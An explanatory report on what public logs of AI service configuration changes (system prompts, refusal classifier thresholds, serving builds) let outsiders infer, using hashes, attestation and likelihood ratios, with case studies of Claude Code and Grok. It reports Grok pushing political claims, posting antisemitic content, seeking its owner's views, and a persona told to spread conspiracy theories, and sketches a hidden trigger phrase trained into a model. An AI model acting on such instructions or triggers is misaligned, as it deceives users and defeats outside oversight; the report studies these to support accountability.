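# What a Logged Change to an AI Service's Configuration Tells an Outside Reader

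## What a configuration log records, and how to measure what an entry says

A configuration log is a record of the changes a company makes to an AI service, kept so that others can detect any rewriting of past entries. The company that runs the service, called the operator, writes the entries. A verifier is anyone outside the operator who reads them to learn about the service, such as a user, researcher, auditor or regulator. Operators change their services often, and many of these changes leave the model's name unchanged. The log gives such changes a public trace, but it is much less settled whether a verifier can conclude anything from that trace about how the service now behaves.

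### The parts of a deployed service

The model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. When a user types a question, the service puts a system prompt in front of it. The operator writes this text, which users often cannot see, to give instructions on matters such as tone, length and permitted topics. A refusal classifier, a separate model, may score the question for danger, and may score the answer too. If the score reaches a set threshold, the service refuses, blocks the answer or switches to another model. Settings such as the "temperature" fix how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Serving software loads the weights, handles the requests and sends the answers back. Engineers compile that software from source code, and each compiled version is called a serving build. Together, these make up the configuration, which is everything besides the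 user's input that determines the service's answers.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes that operators make after release by the layer they affect. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for instance through further training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computation. System-layer changes alter the prompt, the classifiers, the tools, the sources the model can search, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests) and model swaps in the middle of a conversation. They observe that current AI rules apply mainly to the weights, while many changes happen in the surrounding system.

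A stable name is therefore weak evidence of a stable service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases, all documented in public notes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which computation produced an answer, lists substitutions that customers cannot see: a smaller model under heavy load, a coarser quantization, a cheaper system prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a stored answer to someone else's similar question.

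### Hashes, and logs that expose rewriting

Configuration logs rely on one cryptographic tool, the hash. A hash algorithm maps a message of any length to a fixed-length digest, also called a hash, according to *Hash Functions* by NIST, the American standards institute. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns both a one-line prompt and a file of several hundred gigabytes into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. According to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, any change to the message will, with very high probability, produce a different digest, so in practice files with equal hashes are identical.

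Unequal hashes reveal much less than equal ones. A verifier who has only the two hashes can tell that something differs, but not how much or where. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message and removing a safety check both replace the old hash's 64 characters with 64 unrelated ones.

Hashes also make a log hard to rewrite. In the simplest design, a chain, each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. If an operator later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, and a verifier who recomputes the chain finds the break there. But the operator could also recompute every later hash and present a new chain with no visible break. A chain therefore protects past entries only if someone outside the operator has kept a copy of a recent hash to compare against.

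Larger public logs use a Merkle tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies it in detail. The log hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the tree head hash, so anyone who has stored that hash can detect the change.

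The tree also lets a verifier check the log without downloading all of it. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the path to the top. In Laurie and colleagues' seven-entry example, the fourth entry needs three. A second proof, the consistency proof, shows that today's log contains last month's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Its length grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a million entries require at most 21 hashes.

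Two limits of certificate logs also apply to logs for AI services. Certificate logs let the people concerned find out about a bad certificate, but they do not prevent anyone from issuing one. A dishonest operator can also show different readers different, internally consistent versions of the log, so Laurie and colleagues still treat the log as something readers have to trust. Readers can reduce that risk by comparing the tree heads they receive.

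### Audit trails for language models

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe what such a log would contain for a language model. Their audit trail covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents. Software attached to the usual development tools writes an entry when, for example, a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. One type of event, ServingConfigChanged, records changes to a running service, such as a new prompt template, new settings for generating text or a new tool. In their view, the trail should record enough for a reviewer to see when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in outcomes, but it need not include every minor setting.

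People also write entries, such as approval events, which record who authorized a deployment, and waivers, which record who allowed a departure from the usual controls and under what conditions. Each includes a reason, a scope and references to supporting documents. Because these entries are in the same sequence as the technical events, a reviewer can check whether a change went live before or after somebody approved it.

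To show that this is feasible, the three researchers wrote a small Python library that stores events in a SHA-256 hash chain and includes a function for checking the chain. They leave to future work whether auditors can make good use of such records. Their trail is primarily for the organization's own reviewers, who can query it, while outsiders receive exported extracts. For exchanges between companies, they suggest publishing signed references and hashes while keeping the underlying material private.

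In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a customer follows guidance from a bank's mortgage assistant towards a product that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. Investigators can use the audit trail to establish which model version was live, which prompt template and settings were active, and who had approved them. To find out why the customer received this advice, they still have to study the conversations and interview staff. Ojewale and colleagues write more generally that an audit trail lets a reader trace what happened and in what order, but does not explain what caused what.

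### Three example entries

The informative part of an entry is usually the diff, the recorded difference between the configuration before and after a change. For text, the diff shows the lines added or removed. For a number, it shows the old and new values. Compiled software has a diff too, but few people could read it and operators seldom publish the files, so the log is likely to hold only a hash of each version. Three invented entries, one of each kind, serve as examples throughout.

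| Entry | Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | System prompt | (no such line) | "Keep answers under 150 words." |
| B | Threshold of the refusal classifier | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | Serving build | hash beginning 9f3c… | hash beginning 41ab… |

Anyone can understand Entry A. Entry B is just as exact, and a verifier who knows how the classifier works can infer that requests scoring between 0.50 and 0.70 used to trigger a refusal and no longer do. But the verifier can't tell from the two numbers what those requests are or how many arrive in a day. Entry C contains nothing that a person could interpret.

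### Five questions about an entry

A verifier who opens the log may want to know any of five things:

- Is the entry unaltered?
- Is the configuration it describes the one that the operator is serving?
- What changed?
- How did the service's behaviour change?
- Is that acceptable?

They are easy to run together, because a strong answer to one can look like an answer to the next.

A hash chain or Merkle tree lets a reader check that an entry is unaltered, and attestation lets them check that the operator is really serving the recorded configuration. Certain processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. The processor hashes the code it loads there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware, and a remote party compares the signed hash with the expected one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes such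 a deployment, in which the attestation covers the system image and the permitted software containers. The attested software contains the expected hashes of the model files, and a loader checks the downloaded weights against them before the model can start.

Other proposals extend the check to more parts of the configuration. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that operators commit to hashes of the filtering policies and sampling settings as well as the weights, and that they sign every policy change and record it in a tamper-evident log. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a registry of system prompts. At every call, the institution running an AI agent would compare the hash of the running prompt with the registered one and suspend the agent if they differ. This would catch an unrecorded change like the one in entry A at the first request after it was made.

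From here on, this report assumes that the entry is unaltered and that the operator is serving what it describes, unless a passage states otherwise. This is generous to current practice. Abraham and Bucknall, who compiled a Silent Updates Scorecard of what operators disclose, found that none of the nine model providers in their sample lets an outsider verify that the system it serves is the one in its safety documents. But the assumption separates the problem of whether a record can be trusted from the problem of what it leaves out. The two need different remedies, because better cryptography can make a record more trustworthy but can't add information the operator omitted.

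Entries A and B fully record what changed, while entry C records almost nothing about it. None of the three shows by itself how behaviour changed, so somebody has to predict the effect from the diff or measure it. Judging whether the new behaviour is acceptable also requires a standard, which no log can supply. A hospital and a school could agree on exactly what the new threshold in entry B lets through and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

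### The likelihood ratio

It is easy to call an entry "informative" and harder to say how informative it is. The likelihood ratio gives a measure. It compares how probable a piece of evidence would be if some claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. A verifier multiplies the odds they held before seeing the evidence by the ratio to get their new odds.

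Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the new build in entry C makes the service less safe, and that 2 in every 100 build changes do so (a made-up figure, like the others in this example). Every build change produces a new hash, whether or not the change is harmful. The probability of seeing a new hash is therefore 1 in either case, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. A verifier who thought there was a 2% chance of harm before looking at the hash should still think it is 2% afterwards.

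Now suppose the operator attaches the result of a safety test that flags 70% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. The counts for 10,000 build changes are as follows.

| Test result | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 490 | about 22% |
| Clean | 60 | 9,310 | about 0.6% |
| All changes | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14, and raises the probability of harm from 2% to about 22%. A clean result has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or roughly 0.32, and lowers it to about 0.6%. A flagged build is still probably harmless, because harmless changes are much more common than harmful ones. But the result gives a verifier good reason to treat flagged and clean builds differently, which the bare hash did not.

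The ratio does not depend on the starting figure. If 20 in 100 build changes were harmful, the same test would raise a verifier's estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to about 78% after a flag, and lower it to about 7% after a clean result. Two readers who disagree about how careful the operator is can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence, if they know how often the test flags harmful changes and how often it flags harmless ones. They cannot calculate the ratio from an entry that records only "passed". A test that flagged 70% of harmful changes and 70% of harmless ones would raise many flags but have a ratio of exactly 1.

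A likelihood ratio always applies to a particular claim, so entry C has to be judged separately for each claim. It is close to conclusive evidence that the operator replaced its serving software on Tuesday. It also bears indirectly on safety. Suppose the operator changes the build on one day in ten. Without a log, a verifier would put the chance that a harmful build arrived on any given day at 0.2%. The entry raises this to 2%, because it shows that the build changed that day. That increase may be reason enough to run a test the same day. Once the verifier knows that a change took place, the new hash gives no further evidence about whether the change did harm.

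### The sceptical argument

There is a case for saying that configuration logs miss the point altogether. It runs as follows:

1. Verifiers care about how the service behaves.
2. The log records the service's configuration.
3. People outside the operator cannot derive the behaviour from the configuration.
4. Therefore verifiers cannot learn from the entries what they want to know.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) made this argument in *Semantic Remote Attestation* about "trusted computing", hardware that computer makers were then promoting as a way for one machine to prove to another which software it was running. They objected that a distant party wants to know whether a program abides by some security policy, but receives proof only that one exact program file is running, and must trust the vendor's word about how that file behaves. Cryptography, they wrote, is good at certifying entities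 but not suited to certifying behaviour. They added that because users install patches in any combination and order, the number of possible program files grows exponentially, and a list of approved hashes is always likely to be out of date.

Sadeghi and Stüble reached a similar view in the same year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They argued that the party asking for proof is hardly ever interested in the specific configuration and wants to know whether the machine has certain properties, such as strict separation of processes. They also judged it difficult, and perhaps impossible in practice, to determine such properties from a configuration. More than twenty years later, Imamura (2026) finds in *Attestable Audit* that this gap remains for closed software. A verifier can compute the expected hash independently if the program is public, but otherwise has to accept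 the vendor's figure and can confirm only that something with that hash is running.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The first, about what verifiers care about, is broadly right but has exceptions. The bank's investigators needed to know which prompt was live on a certain date, and a regulator checking a promise not to alter a service during an election would want the record of changes. The second premise is true of a minimal log more or less by definition, though an operator can attach other material to an entry.

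The critics who argued that outsiders cannot infer a program's behaviour from its configuration also proposed ways around the problem. Haldar and colleagues would run the program inside a trusted layer of software that analyses or monitors it and then attests to a stated property, such as the absence of arbitrary network connections. Sadeghi and Stüble would have a trusted third party evaluate a configuration and certify its properties. Imamura runs automated audits of secret source code inside protected hardware and ties the result to the code's hash, so that an outsider can rely on the result without seeing the program. The prototype uses a standard security scanner for Python. One weakness, which Imamura points out, is that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones.

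In all these schemes, somebody attaches a second piece of evidence to the hash, and the hash identifies which configuration that evidence is about. The hash itself is still uninformative about behaviour. It is uncertain how far this approach carries over to language models. The properties in these papers belong to ordinary programs, and a tool can often establish them by analysing the code. Such a tool could not work out from a chatbot's serving software how often the chatbot refuses reasonable medical questions. At present, somebody has to put those questions to the service and count the refusals.

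The sceptic's wording also sets a higher standard than a verifier needs, because deriving behaviour from configuration means working it out with near certainty. Any entry with a likelihood ratio well away from 1 helps a user deciding whether to rely on a service, or a regulator deciding which of fifty changes to investigate. The third premise is therefore the one to test, separately for each kind of entry, because an outsider can infer much more from a line of plain English than from a 64-character hash.

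## System prompt changes: readable text, unmeasured effect

Entry A should be the easiest of the three examples for a verifier to interpret, because its diff is a plain English sentence: "Keep answers under 150 words." The purpose of a prompt change is usually clear too, and here the operator wants shorter answers. A prompt diff is close to conclusive evidence of what an operator asked its model to do.

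The verifier still has to guess whether the model will obey, how much its answers will change, and what else will change with them. Even the effect of a word limit is hard to predict exactly. For *BeLLMan* (2025), researchers asked models of several sizes to summarize 100 papers, ten times each, at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. The larger models generally came closer to the target, and adding the word "exactly" brought one of them, Gemma-3, noticeably closer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same request for brief answers shortened large models' output by 60% and small models' by 15%. A reader of entry A who doesn't know the model can predict the direction of the change, but could misjudge its size by a factor of four.

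The side effects of a prompt change are even harder to predict from its text. Coding agents are models that read, edit and run software on a user's behalf. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that when code was already correct, these agents made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. An instruction to fix the code or else abstain reduced these edits, but it also made the agents more likely to leave partly repaired code alone. Someone reading the instruction could easily foresee the first effect but would have little reason to expect the second.

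### The 25-word instruction in Claude Code

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. It works by calling tools, for instance to search files or run tests, and writes messages to the user between calls. On 16 April 2026, when it released its new model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt with the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The same line limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

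Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how this came about. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, though this also made it better at hard problems. Engineers began adapting Claude Code to the new model a few weeks before launch. They tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it with confidence.

Users had been reporting worse results since early March, partly because of two unrelated changes to the product. While investigating, Anthropic ran more ablations, tests in which engineers remove one line from the prompt and measure the effect. This time they used a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after adding it. The company did not name the evaluation or say whether 3% meant percentage points. It said the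 line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so a reader who saw only this diff would have missed part of the cause.

An accidental leak provides a small test of whether a reader could have predicted the harm. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a packaging error exposed the source code of Claude Code on 31 March. According to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), Anthropic's staff were already using a version with the 25-word and 100-word limits, while outside users had a prompt with the words "Be extra concise". Anyone could therefore read the limits about two weeks before outside users received them. Medina did so and wrote in *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* that they cut output by about 1.2%, suggesting that readers add similar instructions to their own projects. One blogger is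 a poor sample of careful readers, but Anthropic's engineers, who had the text, the model and weeks of test results, did not expect harm either.

In hindsight, a reader had some reason to worry. An agent's messages between tool calls can include what it has found and what it plans to do next, so a tight limit on them might affect the work itself. This is a guess, since Anthropic does not explain the mechanism. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a related problem, in which a short reply from a tool can omit something the agent needs and so lead to extra calls. But the 100-word limit had an exception for tasks that needed more, and the public prompt had asked for concision before. A thoughtful reader might have put the chance of some harm at one in ten or one in three, and could not have told from the text which was more accurate.

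A modest experiment might also have missed the harm. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used 288 runs to compare several ways of giving agents a file of project instructions. It found no measurable change in the agents' success rate, but it could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Ablations also need a control. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether stray instructions in old transcripts were making coding agents perform worse. Deleting the suspect lines raised the average number of successful attempts per case, out of four, by 0.60. Deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48, so most of the improvement seems to have come from shortening the text. Shortening is unlikely to explain Anthropic's 3%, because one line adds little length to a long system prompt. But Anthropic's account mentions no comparison with removing other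 lines, which would have shown how much the score moves when nothing important changes.

A public log would have helped users look for the damage, even if they could not have predicted it from the log. Anthropic writes that the three changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, because each affected different users at different times. An entry dated 16 April would have given people whose results worsened that week a specific line to suspect and test. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* asked that operators at least tell users when the prompt has changed. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the verbosity instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. The words that user cited, "short and concise", do not come from the line in question, so the complaint may concern a different instruction,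 which anyone with the diff could have checked.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. Its engineers can read the prompt as well as anyone, and they have concluded that reading a change is not enough to know its effect.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. More than a day after reporters first asked, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a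 specific response on a political topic.

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement and points out that it did not say exactly what had changed. A log entry with the text would have shown this, and few readers would have needed an evaluation to see the problem. The same change may also have had a less obvious effect. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company blamed it for a reply in which Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. That explanation was convenient for xAI, and an outsider could not check it.

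The company responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. This created a kind of configuration log, which was first seriously tested within two months, but nothing proved that the published prompts were the ones in use.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Such claims had to be substantiated, and another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and anyone following the repository had an obvious reason to suspect the prompt change.

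xAI blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that on the night of 7 July an update to "an upstream code path" had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. They remained live for 16 hours. The company said it had run ablations and identified three lines as responsible, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

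Outsiders could not verify this account. Willison noticed, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating that repository by hand, and he recommended that it do so automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The timing doesn't show which change caused the antisemitic posts, because both the published change and the hidden one came before them. Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Three days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". All of these explanations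 could be partly true, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread would do more damage in a model that is already too compliant.

The main problem in July was that the log was incomplete, which the earlier assumption that the log matches the running service rules out. If the log had been complete and the three lines had appeared in a diff on the evening of 7 July, many readers would have objected to the one about giving offence. The other two read like ordinary advice for a social media account. Yet xAI particularly blamed one of those two, the instruction on tone and context, because it led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

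Readers might have done better at predicting the political direction of the published changes. The New York Times asked Grok questions under successive versions of the prompt, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Readers could get a fair idea from the prompt text of where xAI wanted the answers to go, but they could not tell which topics would be harder to shift.

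### Wording, order and conflicting instructions

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) summarizes studies from 2021 and 2024 in which altered phrasing or labels moved scores by up to 30%, and formatting alone by up to 76 points. Newer experiments show more mixed results. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked twenty genes from the same data under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Depending on the model, the two lists overlapped almost completely or hardly at all. Repeating either prompt gave very stable results, so a tester who used only one would have missed the effect of the wording. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the prompts differed slightly in emphasis.

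*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports contrary evidence from models standing in for human participants in psychological studies. When researchers reworded the instructions without changing their content, scores varied by at most 13.3 percentage points, less than they varied across different designs of the simulated participant. A verifier can therefore reasonably expect a change of substance to matter more than a change of phrasing, though a diff that looks like copy-editing could still shift scores by as much as 13 points, which is a lot.

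A diff also shows little about how the new line will interact with other text in a real conversation. There, the operator's instruction competes with the user's request, text returned by tools and notes saved from earlier sessions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used 1,080 scenarios to test which instruction models follow. In one scenario, up to five sources each specify a different style for the field names in a file, such as camelCase or snake_case, and the model can follow only one. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, the kind of message that carried it and its label. They used ordinary code, not an AI judge, to score almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

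The order of conflicting lines had a large effect. When both were in the same message, the model followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When each was in its own message, it followed the first in only 23 to 63%. So swapping two paragraphs of a system prompt, which adds no new words, could reverse which of two conflicting rules the model follows.

The operator's line, placed first in the system message, fared very differently from one model family to another:

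| Model family | Operator's line wins against a later line |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% (two models) |

These rates exclude replies that followed neither instruction. When those are included, the larger gpt-oss model still follows the operator in 51% of cases, compared with about 30% for a Qwen 3.5 model of similar size. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, which probably explains much of the gap, although the families also differ in other ways. Suppose a service has entry A in its prompt and a user asks it for a 1,000-word essay. These results suggest that gpt-oss might well keep to the 150-word limit and that Qwen would probably exceed it, though the log would show the same diff for both. The user would seldom learn that the instructions had clashed, since at most 2.92% of replies mentioned a conflict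 or hedged about it.

Putting an instruction in the system prompt did not reliably give it more weight. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's policy placed first over a competing instruction less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, so Laddha and colleagues cannot tell whether the message type or this neighbouring text caused the gap. They used short, synthetic instructions and did not test commercial services, where the rates may well differ.

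*IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that leading models vary in how well they put the system prompt above a conflicting user request, and that a model that does this well may still follow instructions hidden in a tool's output. Instructions can also conflict by accident. In transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Claude can generally work out what the user wants in such cases, but needs more reasoning to do so.

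### The same line under two models

Anthropic found those clashes while shortening Claude Code's prompt for its newer models. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments in code by default. It knew this was wrong for some requests, but accepted it because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

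That deletion would look far more alarming in a log than the single line of April 2026. The length of a diff is evidently a poor guide to its effect. But the absence of a measured loss deserves some caution, because Anthropic's first tests of the 25-word line found no regression either.

The same prompt can also have different effects on different models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and those failures were enough to break the software's automatic release process. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts that researchers had tuned for one model and tested them on other models, using 400 reasoning questions. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and a prompt that repaired one model's errors did not generally repair another's.

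Still, much of a prompt's effect can carry over from one model to another. The 25-word line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested ten prompts that researchers had developed on a small Qwen model to make its writing more varied. The prompts also improved two much larger Qwen models on all six measures of diversity and novelty. The benefit was smaller between models from different developers. Prompts developed on a Llama and a Mistral model gave the small Qwen model only 64 to 67% of the gain in diversity that the prompts developed on it had achieved.

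A verifier who has seen what a prompt line did in one model has some evidence of what it will do in the next, and more if the models are closely related. A log entry recording new weights is also relevant to the whole prompt, because new weights can slightly change the effect of every instruction even when the prompt's text stays the same.

### When the weights give a harmless line its meaning

A line that nobody would question is even harder for a reader to interpret when the model's training has given that line an unexpected significance. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, came close to this. When users asked for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* cites a question on US immigration policy, where the model's visible reasoning referred to a search for Musk's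 views. The model did not search for his views when asked about the best type of mango. The official system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, but it did contain an instruction to find sources representing all parties on contentious topics.

xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and therefore looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison (2025), who quotes this, also links to the correction on GitHub, which told the model that its "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

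Operators commonly state a model's name and maker in its system prompt. If xAI is right, this harmless-looking information led Grok to search for its owner's political views. Grok may also have learned its name in training, in which case deleting the line would not have helped. A reader of the prompts could have inferred the problem only from the correction, because a new rule against deferring to a company's opinions suggests that the model had been doing so. Prompt diffs often contain this kind of evidence about past behaviour, and it can be stronger than their evidence about future behaviour.

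One experiment shows more directly that a system prompt's effect depends on what happens inside the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts that conflicted with user requests. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually obeyed the user, but its internal activity still indicated which instruction it would follow. When the researchers altered that activity directly, leaving the prompt unchanged, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. This result covers only four conflicts in one model.

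An operator could exploit this. Suppose it trained a model to recommend the operator's products whenever the prompt contained the phrase "spring edition", then added that phrase to the system prompt. The log would show only two harmless-looking words. Even a verifier who read every diff would have to test the service before and after the change to discover the recommendations.

### Instructions that are objectionable on sight

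Defenders of prompt logs can fairly reply that readers can judge some instructions without testing their effect. xAI's website once exposed the prompts for several of Grok's personas, characters that users can talk to. One prompt described an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and included the line "You are a crazy conspiracist." According to 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas*, xAI explicitly told a persona to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a secret global cabal controls the world. Readers can ask whether a company should give such an instruction without measuring how persuasive the persona is. Likewise, the unauthorized change of May 2025, which ordered the model to push a political message, would be objectionable even if it had not affected the model's answers.

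This argument is sound when the claim is about what the operator tried to do, because the text is direct evidence of that and is available on the day of the change. Context can still matter. Users might choose a conspiracist persona as entertainment, but the same words would be much worse in the default prompt.

An objection from someone who reads a prompt diff is much stronger evidence about the service's behaviour than the absence of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 prompt changes make the service worse in some way that matters, and that readers object to 15 of those 50 and to 10 of the 950 harmless changes. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 28.5 and raises the probability of harm from 5% to 60%. If nobody objects, the ratio is about 0.71 and the probability falls only to 3.6%. Under these assumptions, objections are well worth acting on, but a lack of them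 is very little reassurance. The 25-word limit would have been among the 35 harmful changes that nobody questioned.

Operators that expect scrutiny of their prompts may also choose milder words for the same aim, or pursue it through training, which a prompt diff would not record. Training is slower, however. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune that changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Public diffs would at least prevent operators from secretly using the easiest way to change a chatbot's behaviour.

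## Classifier thresholds: why a moved number needs error rates

Entry B records that the operator raised its refusal classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. If nothing else changed, a verifier can be certain of the direction of the effect, which no prompt diff allows. Every request that scores at least 0.70 also scores at least 0.50, so on any given set of requests the classifier now acts on the same ones as before or fewer. It therefore can't block more harmless requests or catch more harmful ones than it did at 0.50.

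The entry doesn't show the size of either effect. The new threshold might let through 100,000 more harmless questions a day and one more dangerous one, or a few hundred more harmless questions and dozens more dangerous ones. To tell these cases apart, a verifier needs to know how often the classifier made each kind of mistake before and after the change.

### Scores and the two kinds of error

A refusal classifier's scores usually run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text looks more like the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. Many requests fall in the middle. A question about how a toxin damages cells could come from a nursing student or a poisoner, and the same wording gets the same score whoever sends it.

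Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the classifier will therefore make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which it acts. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests on which it fails to act. Changing the threshold lowers one rate at the cost of the other, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
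| 0.30 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.02% | 35% |

Engineers plot these pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which usually shows the share of harmful requests caught against the false positive rate. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called an operating point. Raising the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, while retraining the classifier produces a new curve. A better classifier misses fewer harmful requests at the same false positive rate. A reader of entry B hasn't seen the curve, but knows which way the operator moved along it.

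Operators tend to choose a threshold by deciding which errors they can accept. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output, each with its own threshold. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while staying within limits on false positives. Under one limit, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A verifier would learn more from that limit than from the chosen thresholds.

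### An unchanged threshold can block different requests

A threshold is meaningful only for the scores of one particular classifier. Suppose the operator retrains its classifier and each new score is the square of the old one, so the ranking of requests stays the same. A request that used to score 0.60 now scores 0.36. If the threshold stays at 0.50, the service acts only on requests that used to score about 0.71 or more. It then behaves almost as if the operator had made the change in entry B, but the log still shows 0.50.

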